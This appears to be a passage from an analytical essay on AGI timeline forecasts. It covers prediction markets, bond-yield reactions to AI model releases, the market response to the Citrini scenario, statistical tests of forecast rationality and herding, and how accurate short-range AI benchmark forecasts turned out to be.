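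Another Manifold market relies on a monthly poll that asks users whether weak AGI exists but doesn't define AGI. When the market opened, a third of respondents thought weak AGI existed. Traders there earn mana, the site's play money, by predicting other users' opinions, so they have a reason to follow a famous report even if they think it is wrong. Morris and Shin modelled this motive. According to AI Impacts, people could buy mana and give it to charity but not cash it out, so a well-funded sceptic gains little by betting against the crowd.

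### Did the prices follow Metaculus or the reports?

The probabilities don't suggest that Kalshi's traders copied either. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029. Kalshi's prices implied a more than 25% chance that OpenAI would announce it before 2028.

The three Kalshi prices also imply a nearly constant risk from year to year. Of the 85% probability left at the end of 2026, traders put 11 points in 2027, or 13%. Of the 74% left after that, they put 18 points in 2028 and 2029 together, or 13% a year. Extending that rate gives a median in late 2030. Traders who had taken their date from AI 2027 would probably have concentrated their bets around 2027 and 2028. A constant risk looks more like the guess of people with no particular year in mind.

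Changes over time are harder to judge. In late 2025 the price of an announcement during 2026 was 11% on one site and 15% on the other, and Kalshi's was 15% around April. About a third of the year had passed by then, so even an unchanged price means that traders' estimate of the chance of an announcement had risen from a little over 1% a month to nearly 2%. This shift was in the same direction as METR's new measurements and the Metaculus date in the early spring, but opposite to the AI 2027 team's December revision, which gave later dates. However, a few hundred dollars could have moved the Polymarket price by that much, and an announcement also depends on OpenAI's plans.

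Manifold's markets give different dates for AGI. In late 2025, The Information reported that Manifold showed an even chance of AGI before 2036. A few months later, the market in the table reached the same odds for 2030, but only ten people had traded in it, with 291 mana in all. Some of the difference must come from definitions, and some from the small number of traders.

### What a combined index adds

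Some dashboards average the Metaculus and Manifold dates, and sometimes Kalshi's, into a single index. The Metaculus and Manifold dates aren't independent, because several Manifold markets open with a Metaculus date.

Suppose the Metaculus date has an error with a standard deviation of 10 years, and Manifold's traders have private information that is just as accurate. If they ignore Metaculus, averaging the two dates reduces the standard deviation to 7.1 years. If they give Metaculus half the weight, Manifold's price is already that average, with the same 7.1-year error. An index that then averages the price with the Metaculus date gives Metaculus three quarters of the total weight, and its error rises to 7.9 years. In that case, using Manifold alone would be more accurate.

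Under these assumptions, the index looks better supported than Manifold but is less accurate. It is also steadier, which people may mistake for confidence. Real traders might give Metaculus too much or too little weight, in which case adding Metaculus could help or hurt.

An index can also combine forecasts of different events. Averaging the late October 2025 medians of the two Metaculus questions gives August 2030, which isn't a forecast of either event. If the index also includes a contract on an OpenAI press release, it can move because of a legal decision at the company.

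### Why AGI should show up in interest rates

Government bonds avoid most of these problems. Investors trade them in enormous amounts, nobody has to define AGI, and a trader who thinks a thirty-year bond is mispriced can sell it next week. But it is hard to work out what bond prices imply about AGI timelines.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out the standard reasoning. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation) to attract their money. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Both the hopeful and the terrible version of transformative AI should therefore raise rates. In the simplest textbook model:

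real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + γ × growth − an allowance for uncertainty

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Uncertainty lowers the rate because nervous people save more.

In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next few decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Bond prices would then be an independent check on the forecasters, because few bond traders are likely to have read Cotra's report.

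However, this check may not reveal a moderate belief in a coming boom. If γ is 2 and investors are certain that growth will jump from 2% to 11% in ten years, the real yield on a thirty-year bond should be about 12 percentage points higher, which would be easy to see. If they give the jump only a 25% chance, the bond's price should fall by about a quarter, because a payment in thirty years would be worth almost nothing to investors already made rich by the boom. Without a boom, the bond would keep its old value. Spread over thirty years, the fall in price adds only about 0.9 points to the yield. Budget deficits or a change in central bank policy can move yields by as much, so investors could take a ten-year timeline fairly seriously without it being obvious from bond yields.

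Others doubt that expectations of transformative AI would raise interest rates rather than lower them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) distinguishes growth that makes existing goods cheaper from growth that creates goods nobody could buy before. If AI brings treatments for ageing in 2040, a dollar saved until then may be worth more than a dollar now, and people would save more, which would push rates down.

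### Bond yields around model releases

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested how bond investors react to AI news. The first version of their study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found that yields fell around major AI releases. According to MIT Sloan, it covered 15 release dates from five AI labs. (MIT Sloan mistakenly wrote that bond prices fell, but prices rise when yields fall.) In a column for general readers, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), they put the typical fall in ten- to thirty-year yields at more than a tenth of a percentage point.

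The July 2026 version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi measured how much yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, then did the same with 30 days on each side. To test whether chance could explain the result, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and checked how often these produced changes as extreme.

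They also sorted the releases by how the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved in the 15-day window. They counted a release as good news about the speed of progress if the date moved earlier, and as bad news if it moved later. The table gives the p-values, roughly the share of random draws with results as extreme, after correcting for tests on many kinds of bond.

| Releases | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
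|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 after which Metaculus moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 after which Metaculus moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases in the middle row. Within the shorter window, larger moves on Metaculus also went with larger moves in yields. For ten-year inflation-protected bonds, the rank correlation was 0.61 in that window and about 0.22 in the longer one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the releases ranked in exactly the same order on both measures.

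This is some of the best evidence that Metaculus forecasters respond to facts and not only to each other. Treasury yields surely don't depend on a forecasting site, and the site's users are unlikely to be watching ten-year yields when they date AGI. If yields and forecasts move together around releases, the obvious explanation is that traders and forecasters are both reacting to the releases. Chance could still explain part of the pattern, because the sample is small and sixteen of the dates fall in 2025, so their windows overlap. When Andrews and Farboodi dropped any two or three dates, the direction of the result held, but for some combinations it was no longer statistically significant.

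The study can't separate the effect of a model release from that of a report published around the same time. AI 2027 came out seven trading days after Google's Gemini 2.5 and seven before OpenAI's GPT-4.1, within the study's windows for both. It also came out the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so its effect on bond prices that week can't be separated from theirs.

### Why did yields fall?

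Under Chow and colleagues' argument, good news about AI should raise yields. In the simplest version of the model, the falls in yields mean that each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by almost 3 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and they discuss other explanations.

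One explanation is that the gains from AI go to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to lose income. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Another explanation is that the newly rich save most of their gains, which pushes rates down. A third, from the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this, because the price of insurance against a US default mostly didn't move.

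None of these explains why yields fell on good news and failed to rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't actually bad. A different Metaculus question asks whether AI of human-level intelligence will exist before 2040. That probability rose by an average of half a point around the 13 releases in the bottom row, and by 1.3 points around the other 17. Forecasters could become less confident that AI would pass one strict test, which includes a robot requirement, while becoming more confident that something like AGI was coming.

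Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. The date of AGI would not obviously depend on who can download a model, so investors may be responding to who will earn the profits.

Share prices also respond to AI releases. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), shares that usually move with AI news beat those least tied to it by about 1.1% in the three days around 29 releases by leading labs. For 36 releases by other developers, the gap was 0.3%. So investors can tell a major model from a minor one. But these gains don't show when investors expect AGI, because a share can rise on a forecast of next year's sales, which would be the same whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2060.

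### Old news and fiction

If investors react to releases because releases contain facts, a text without new facts should leave prices alone. It doesn't always.

In May 1998 the *New York Times* ran a front-page Sunday article about two drugs that had made tumours disappear in mice. Shares in EntreMed, the small company developing them, had closed at $12.06 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52. Huberman and Regev, in *Speculating on a Cure of Cancer*, called the article a non-event because *Nature* had published the finding more than five months earlier and newspapers, including the *Times*, had already covered it.

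The earlier reaction indicates how much investors valued the findings when they were new. The Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs* recalled that EntreMed's shares rose 28% to $15.25 when *Nature* published the study. The newspaper article raised them by about 330% by the close of trading. The company's chief financial officer credited the article rather than any new science. Strickland, writing for the trade publication BioWorld, reported that 23.5 million shares changed hands that Monday, although only 12.3 million were outstanding. She quoted an analyst whose price target had been $22.

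Trading corrected some of this, since the price fell by $33 between the opening and the close. But it stayed above $30 for weeks afterward, and other biotechnology companies' shares rose too. Anyone who thought the price was absurd had to borrow shares to bet against it, without knowing when the enthusiasm would end. Some buyers may also have reasonably thought that a front-page story would bring the company partners and funding.

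A report more like AI 2027 appeared on Sunday 22 February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. It looks back from an imagined June 2028, when AI agents have replaced much of the white-collar workforce, consumer spending has collapsed, unemployment is above 10% and share prices have halved. Citrini stated that it was a scenario, not a prediction.

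On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points and only 27% of stocks rose. In a market note that afternoon, the trader James DePorre (2026) named the Citrini text as the primary reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. According to GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026), Citrini's founder said he would never have released the text for free if he had known what it could do to the market.

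Most of the financial press that Monday blamed the losses on President Trump's efforts to save his tariffs. A columnist at TheStreet Pro agreed that these had hurt, but put more of the blame on AI fears. He added that his site had discussed the memo's worries for quite some time. Investors were also already nervous. Earlier in the month, an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer warning white-collar workers to be afraid had collected 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

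Economists were unimpressed by the scenario. Within four days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarized it as arguing that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. The Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded five weeks later, introduced the essay as "famous but flawed". Halperin had argued that AGI should raise interest rates, and he was there partly to discuss why rates still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

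Even if Citrini caused the whole fall, it needn't have persuaded anyone of its date. If a crisis would halve share prices, each rise of two percentage points in its probability justifies a fall of about 1%. A trader who raised the chance from 1% to 3% would sell, while still thinking the scenario very unlikely. A trader who thought it nonsense might also sell, expecting others to do so. Someone who had already expected such a crisis in 2035 might sell because 2028 now seemed possible, and she is the only one of the three whose timeline the text changed.

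On Metaculus, the date for general AI moved only three months earlier during February, and that change may have begun before the essay came out, so it doesn't show whether the essay had an effect. EntreMed and Citrini do show that people with money at stake can react to more than facts. But share prices don't contain dates, so they can't be used to test whether readers of a timeline report keep its date.

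## Statistical tests on forecast revisions and shared errors

Forecast histories, unlike share prices, contain dates, and economists can detect some kinds of bad reasoning in these histories before anyone knows the outcome. The method best suited to AGI forecasts relies on the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives an equation relating a rational forecaster's revisions to her uncertainty. When she gives an event a probability p and revises it as news comes in, her movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and zero when she is certain either way. If she is rational, her expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty.

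The proof is short. When p changes to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster can't expect her next probability to be higher or lower than her current one, because she would then adjust the current one immediately. So p − q is zero on average, and so is the whole expression.

For example, suppose someone forecasts whether two coins will both land heads. She starts at 25%, which gives an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, her forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, equal to her initial uncertainty.

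Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 0.1 to 0.4, down to 0.2 and up to 0.6. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.16, so her movement is 0.29. Her uncertainty rises by 0.15, from 0.09 to 0.24. Her excess movement is therefore 0.29 + 0.15, or 0.44.

This path doesn't show that the forecaster is swayed by every headline, even if it looks that way, because the equation holds only on average. A rational person who starts at 0.1 can reach 0.6 up to one time in six. If it happened more often, the event itself would have to happen more than 10% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, from a start of 0.1, a total movement above 1.64 would be rare enough to reject rationality on a single path. The path above will finish with a total movement of 0.45 if AGI arrives by 2030 and 0.65 if it doesn't.

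The test needs many paths to be informative. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before trusting the result. Eleven paths like the one above would be enough, but most revisions are far smaller. A change of 5 percentage points has a movement of only 0.0025, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 of them. The paths should also concern different events. If a thousand people raise their probability of AGI by 2030 in the same month, they are probably responding to the same news, and their thousand paths provide little more evidence than one.

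Augenblick and Rabin had better data, from 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Those who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, so this seems to be a personal habit. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved too much by less than 5%.

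Overreacting to news and forgetting earlier evidence both make forecasts move too much. In one simulation, a person who discounted earlier evidence by 5% at each step moved their forecasts 14% too much.

Copying another person's forecasts doesn't necessarily make a forecaster fail the test. If Lifland revises his probabilities rationally and a reader enters his latest number every time he publishes one, her record is the same as his and passes. The test can detect only a reader who gives a report too much weight, moves her forecast too far and then has to move it back.

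### Applying the test to dates

Most quoted AGI forecasts are dates rather than probabilities, and dates alone aren't enough to test whether a forecaster revised rationally. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of point forecasts could come from a rational forecaster if nobody knows how uncertain she was. A median that jumps ten years and back again would be strange for someone who was sure of the date to within two years, but not for someone who thought AGI could come in 2030 or 2130. Once the spread is known, the equation applies again, and the expected squared movement in the forecaster's average date equals the expected fall in the variance of her forecast.

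Metaculus publishes the spread of forecasts for its general AI question, which allows a rough calculation. Between February 2025 and the reading from July to October 2026, the median moved about three years later and then nearly all the way back. The squared changes between the available readings add up to about 14. If the crowd's distribution were a bell curve, the narrowing of its middle half would mean that the variance fell from about 73 to about 40. The squared changes add up to less than half of that drop, so on this estimate the crowd moved too little to match its growing confidence.

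That would suggest underreaction, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single forecast path and uses the median in place of the average. The real distribution also has a long tail of late dates, which can dominate the variance without affecting the middle half.

### A median that keeps falling

A rational forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable. If forecasters expect the median date to be earlier next year, they should move it earlier now. A median that keeps falling predictably therefore suggests that forecasters are updating too slowly.

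Suppose some news justifies a date ten years earlier, but a forecaster moves only 40% of the remaining distance each quarter. Her date moves by 4 years, then 2.4, then 1.4, and anyone who saw the first change could predict the rest. Her squared changes eventually add up to 25, while a single ten-year jump would have given 100. Slow updating therefore shows up as too little movement.

But a rational forecaster can also move the same way many times in a row. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a new technique will lead to AGI in 2030. Otherwise it will stall during one of the next five quarters, each equally likely, and AGI will come in 2050. Her average date is 2040. Each quarter without a stall makes her more confident in the technique, and her date moves to 2038.9, 2037.5, 2035.7, 2033.3 and finally 2030. She has revised her date five times in the same direction without bias, because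 in every quarter there was a 10–17% chance that it would jump to 2050.

Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one makes his victory slightly more likely, so if he wins, a rational observer's probability rises steadily along the way.

In these examples the slow updater's changes get smaller and the rational forecaster's get larger, but real news doesn't arrive in such a regular pattern. Looking at more forecasters wouldn't help either, since everyone watching the same technique would see the same run of good results. Testing whether people are generally slow to update would require many different technologies, including some that stalled. If the Metaculus crowd had merely been slow to update, a trend fitted to its past dates should have continued, but the line a commenter fitted in 2023 stopped fitting when the date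 moved later in 2025.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their dates too much after each new benchmark score and too little after something like the release of ChatGPT. Their dates will then fluctuate from week to week and drift from year to year.

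A group's forecast can also drift when its individual members are not slow to update. Stock analysts underreact to news as a group but overreact as individuals. Taipliadis (2025) argues in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors* that this happens because they overvalue private information and underweight public information. A timeline report is public, so forecasters who behaved like these analysts would give it too little weight.

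### Herding and anchoring among professional forecasters

Researchers can test stock analysts more directly, because companies soon report what they earned. Suppose an analyst privately expects earnings of $2.40 a share and the consensus is $2.00. If she herds toward the consensus, she might publish $2.20, and the real figure will be above her forecast more than half the time. If she exaggerates her difference from the consensus and publishes $2.60, the real figure will be below it more than half the time. In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) built a test on this and found that analysts exaggerate in this way.

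Their statistic averages the share of above-consensus forecasts that turn out too high and the share of below-consensus forecasts that turn out too low. A value below 0.5 means that forecasters herd, a value above 0.5 means that they exaggerate, and 0.5 means that they do neither. A common shock doesn't look like herding on this measure. If a recession pushes earnings below everyone's forecasts, for example, the first share is 1 and the second is 0, so the average is still 0.5.

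A test for AGI forecasts would need this protection more than anything else, but Bernhardt and colleagues get it by comparing forecasts with outcomes, so nobody can run their test on AGI dates yet.

Tests on other professionals give mixed results. Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, applied the same test to growth and inflation forecasts and found that forecasters exaggerated their differences except at the shortest horizon, when they tended to herd. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found herding in stock recommendations. Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus, which suggests that investors expect analysts to stay near it. AGI dates may be more like recommendations than earnings forecasts, because there is no quarterly report to check them against.

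In *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, Campbell and Sharpe (2009) found broad evidence in surveys from 1990 to 2006 that professional forecasters also anchor, keeping their predictions of monthly economic data too close to the previous months' figures. Bond yields reacted only to the part of each forecast error that anchoring didn't predict, so traders seem to have allowed for the bias. This test also requires known outcomes, and an AGI forecaster has no previous month's figure to anchor on, only earlier forecasts.

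One kind of herding test checks whether forecasters above the consensus tend to revise down next time, and whether those below it tend to revise up. It doesn't need outcomes, so anyone with the individual forecast histories could run it on AGI dates today. But Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, showed that random noise can make forecasters appear to herd when they don't.

Suppose forecasters ignore each other and all expect 2035, but each enters a date with a random error of a few years. Someone who entered 2040 last time will on average enter 2035 this time, so she appears to have moved all the way to the consensus even though she never looked at it. In the test by Bernhardt and colleagues, the same random errors look like exaggeration, because the true date will usually be closer to the consensus than her 2040 was.

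Allayioti and Garratt reported similar results in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, using forecasts of nine currencies between 1995 and 2024. The revision test indicated herding in 86% of cases when they compared forecasters with the current consensus, but in only 44% when they used an earlier consensus. A test based on forecast errors showed neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, and mostly exaggeration in the rest. They concluded that the forecasters differed mainly because of their own views and noise.

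Clements found that random noise doesn't distort one version of the revision test, but the test still fails if people have late or incomplete information. A Metaculus user who returns to a question every six months has missed news that the crowd has already used, so she would move towards the crowd even if she worked independently.

The width of people's forecast ranges might help distinguish herding from anchoring. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* shows theoretically that experts who herd give centres that are too similar and ranges that are too wide, whereas anchoring tends to make ranges too narrow. But using this test would require knowing how wide the range for AGI should be without either effect.

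### How short-range AI forecasts turned out

Some forecasts about AI have already resolved. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast, around the start of 2025, where AI would be at the end of that year. Most had heard of the survey through a newsletter or on X, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Cotra took part and came third.

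| Question | Starting point shown in the review | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
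| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The errors went in both directions, so the group wasn't consistently too optimistic or too sceptical about AI. The largest commercial error was on revenue, and part of it may have come from a shared anchor. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of the year the true total was about $6.4 billion.

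The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, but revenue rose 4.8-fold. Growth of 3.4-fold from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains at most about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from expecting too little growth. If the outdated figure did lower people's forecasts, it made hundreds of them wrong in the same direction without anyone copying anyone else.

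AI 2027 shared some of the survey's errors but not others. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace by early 2026, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario's forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, and the survey's forecast was also too high. The scenario was closer on OpenAI's revenue, with a forecast of $18 billion and a result of about $20 billion.

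The survey's respondents can't have taken their SWE-Bench forecast from AI 2027, which came out later. Both they and the scenario's writers had seen the best score jump to about 72% at the end of 2024, and several respondents argued that benchmarks saturate quickly after such a jump. This looks more like a shared reading of the evidence than copying, although the scenario's writers may have known what the respondents thought.

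### Almost everyone too slow

The errors became more one-sided in the following months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and AI company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

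Mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

Within weeks, AI also passed or came close to the LEAP panel's end-of-2026 forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey started from a baseline of 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. In May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

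The experts' figure implies that time horizons double about every seven months, which was METR's older estimate of the trend. Doubling every four months, as Kokotajlo expected, would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6 hours. The experts and superforecasters may have agreed because they used the same published growth rate, although guessing that the figure would roughly double would have given similar answers.

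The panel's forecasters may have relied on a common source, but that source would be a measurement, not a timeline report. Sharing an unusual mistake is evidence of copying, and AI 2027 would have led them to a different mistake from the one they made. The graph of time horizons that its authors originally shared contained an error that made the curve too steep. By early 2026, real progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the authors' actual model. Forecasters who copied the graph would have predicted time horizons that were too long, whereas the panel's forecasts were too short.

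The FrontierMath forecasts are another reason to doubt that the panel was following the AI forecasting community. The survey's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The panel would have done better by copying the survey's median.

Todd blames his early errors on two things. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that on a benchmark whose scores grow by a steady multiple, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who had never met could easily have made both mistakes, and they would then all have predicted progress that was too slow.

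Copying is unlikely to explain why groups as different as AI researchers, superforecasters and the public erred in the same direction. But these errors don't show that the groups' forecasts were independent. A single unexpected speed-up in progress made dozens of forecasts wrong. If all these groups had underestimated ten unrelated technologies, that would be strong evidence that people generally underestimate technological progress, but they have underestimated only one.

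The surprise also gave everyone who checks their forecasts against results a reason to shorten their AGI timeline at about the same time. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that. Other forecasters who made the same correction would have changed their forecasts as he did, whether or not they had read a timeline report.

It is less clear how much a good or bad record of forecasting benchmarks should change anyone's AGI date. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Erdil and Lifland disagree about AGI largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to how close it is than Lifland does.
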